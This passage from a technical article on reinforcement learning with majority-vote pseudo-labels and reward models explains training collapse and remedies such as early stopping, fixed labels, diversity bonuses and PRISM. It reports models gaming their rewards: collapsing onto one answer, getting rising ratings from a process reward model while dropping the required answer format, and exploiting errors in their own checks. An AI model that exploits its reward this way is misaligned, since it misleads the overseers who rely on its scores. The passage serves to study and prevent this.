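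In Ding's simplified model, this happens once the number of training questions exceeds roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial push, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each question, and G is larger when the generator starts out less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In the version with two possible answers and three votes, a small push fades, however many questions there are, if the generator already gives its preferred answer to each question more than about 79% of the time.

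Ding also trained a small neural network in which this shared influence could be switched off. The network never collapsed with the influence off, but the collapse returned when it was switched back on. However, the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

The number of training questions also affects whether larger models remain stable. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but began exploiting the reward with 512 or more. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training on the full DAPO set collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

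AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, which helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such large gains on it. Each question's samples soon agree, and the generator stops learning before it can drift towards giving different questions the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues also found that the model settled on a single response to nearly every AIME 2024 question, but its accuracy stayed high.

### Delaying or preventing collapse

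The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy is near its peak. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on those questions was highest. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so even this small sample showed roughly when to stop.

They also tried taking all the labels from the original model before training began. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels. With fixed labels, a generator that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on questions whose label is 1. But wherever the original model's majority answer was wrong, the label stays wrong throughout training.

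Another option is to train only on easier questions. The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's samples agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset. Agreement quickly reached about 90%, which left little to learn from. The researchers note that collapse could still occur with longer training.

Developers can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied a bonus of −c·log(share), where "share" is the fraction of samples that give the same answer and c sets the bonus's strength. Suppose G − 1 of G samples agree and one differs. The majority samples earn 1 for agreeing, but the odd one earns a bonus larger by c·log(G − 1). The bonus therefore stops the last minority answer from disappearing only if

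c > 1/log(G − 1),

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. The threshold is two to three times higher if developers add the bonus after the algorithm has rescaled the rewards.

The two researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. With c = 0.6, the bonus kept the model from collapsing onto one answer on nearly all the problems. The table shows its effect on accuracy.

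| Generator | One sample | Coverage, 32 samples | Best of 32 by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Trained on the vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained on the vote plus the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved more correct answers but gave up most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. Reranking worked best with the untrained generator, so training on the vote had made the samples less useful to a scorer. Hwang and Hwang also proved, for a model that treats each question separately, that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the correct answer to Question B in the pool but can't make that answer the majority.

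Ding's bonus rewarded variety across questions instead. It stopped the small network from giving every question the same answer, but the network learned other patterns unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell.

Several other methods make the labels harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) supervises the model with other versions of the data and separates the reward from the current generator. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can correct a mistake even when enough samples share it to pass a strict agreement threshold.

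### Training against a reward model

Unlike a majority vote, a reward model can keep its weights fixed while the generator changes, so answering 1 to every question doesn't automatically earn a high score. But the generator can learn to write solutions that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n can only select such solutions from those the generator already writes, while training can make them more common.

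In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the ratings of GenPRM-7B, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning. Measured accuracy rose and then suddenly dropped, while the ratings kept rising and the solutions stayed about the same length. The model had stopped putting its final answer in the required box, so the grading program counted its solutions as wrong. At least part of the drop was therefore due to formatting rather than worse reasoning.

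The researchers' remedy, PRISM, combines the process reward model's ratings with self-certainty, the measure of generator confidence that Kang and colleagues used to weight votes. It compares each kind of reward with the average for the same question, then adds the two results. The table shows accuracy after six passes through the training data.

| Training reward | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
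|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.6% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Self-certainty | 1.1% | 12.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% |
| Process reward model | 74.6% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 58.0% |
| PRISM | 82.3% | 63.6% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| True answers | 84.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 72.0% |

Training on self-certainty alone ruined the 3B model, and training on the process reward model alone left the 7B model worse than before training. PRISM, which combines the two rewards, did better than either alone. Rewarding self-certainty encouraged the models to box their answers, so some of PRISM's advantage may come from formatting. The researchers did not test the vote as a reward, so these results don't show whether a process reward model would stabilise training on the vote in the same way.

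A scorer can be more reliable when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own expressions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models exploited errors in the checking, but accuracy then recovered and the models kept improving. An instruction-tuned model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

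### Which failure is easier to notice

A model that collapses onto one answer gives the same reply to unrelated questions, so the collapse is easy to notice without an answer key. In the DAPO experiment, agreement among the samples and divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. High agreement alone does not indicate collapse, because the model trained on the easier third of DAPO reached it without collapsing.

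A generator that has learned to exploit a reward model can be harder to catch, because it may still give different answers to different questions, with solutions of normal length and rising scores. Anyone who read the solutions in the PRISM experiment could see the missing boxes, but not everyone would notice a subtle error in a convincing argument. Ghimire and colleagues warn that training on such proxies can produce persuasive but incorrect outputs.

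Training on the vote can also fail unnoticed on individual questions when the generator's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a decisive majority for a wrong answer can look highly reliable, and that such majorities generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

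Before training, the split votes on Question B are at least a sign that the answer is uncertain. After training, nearly all the samples agree, just as they do on Question A. Checking whether the model gives the same answer to different questions would not reveal the mistake, but comparing its answers with the true ones on a small sample of questions could show how common such mistakes are.
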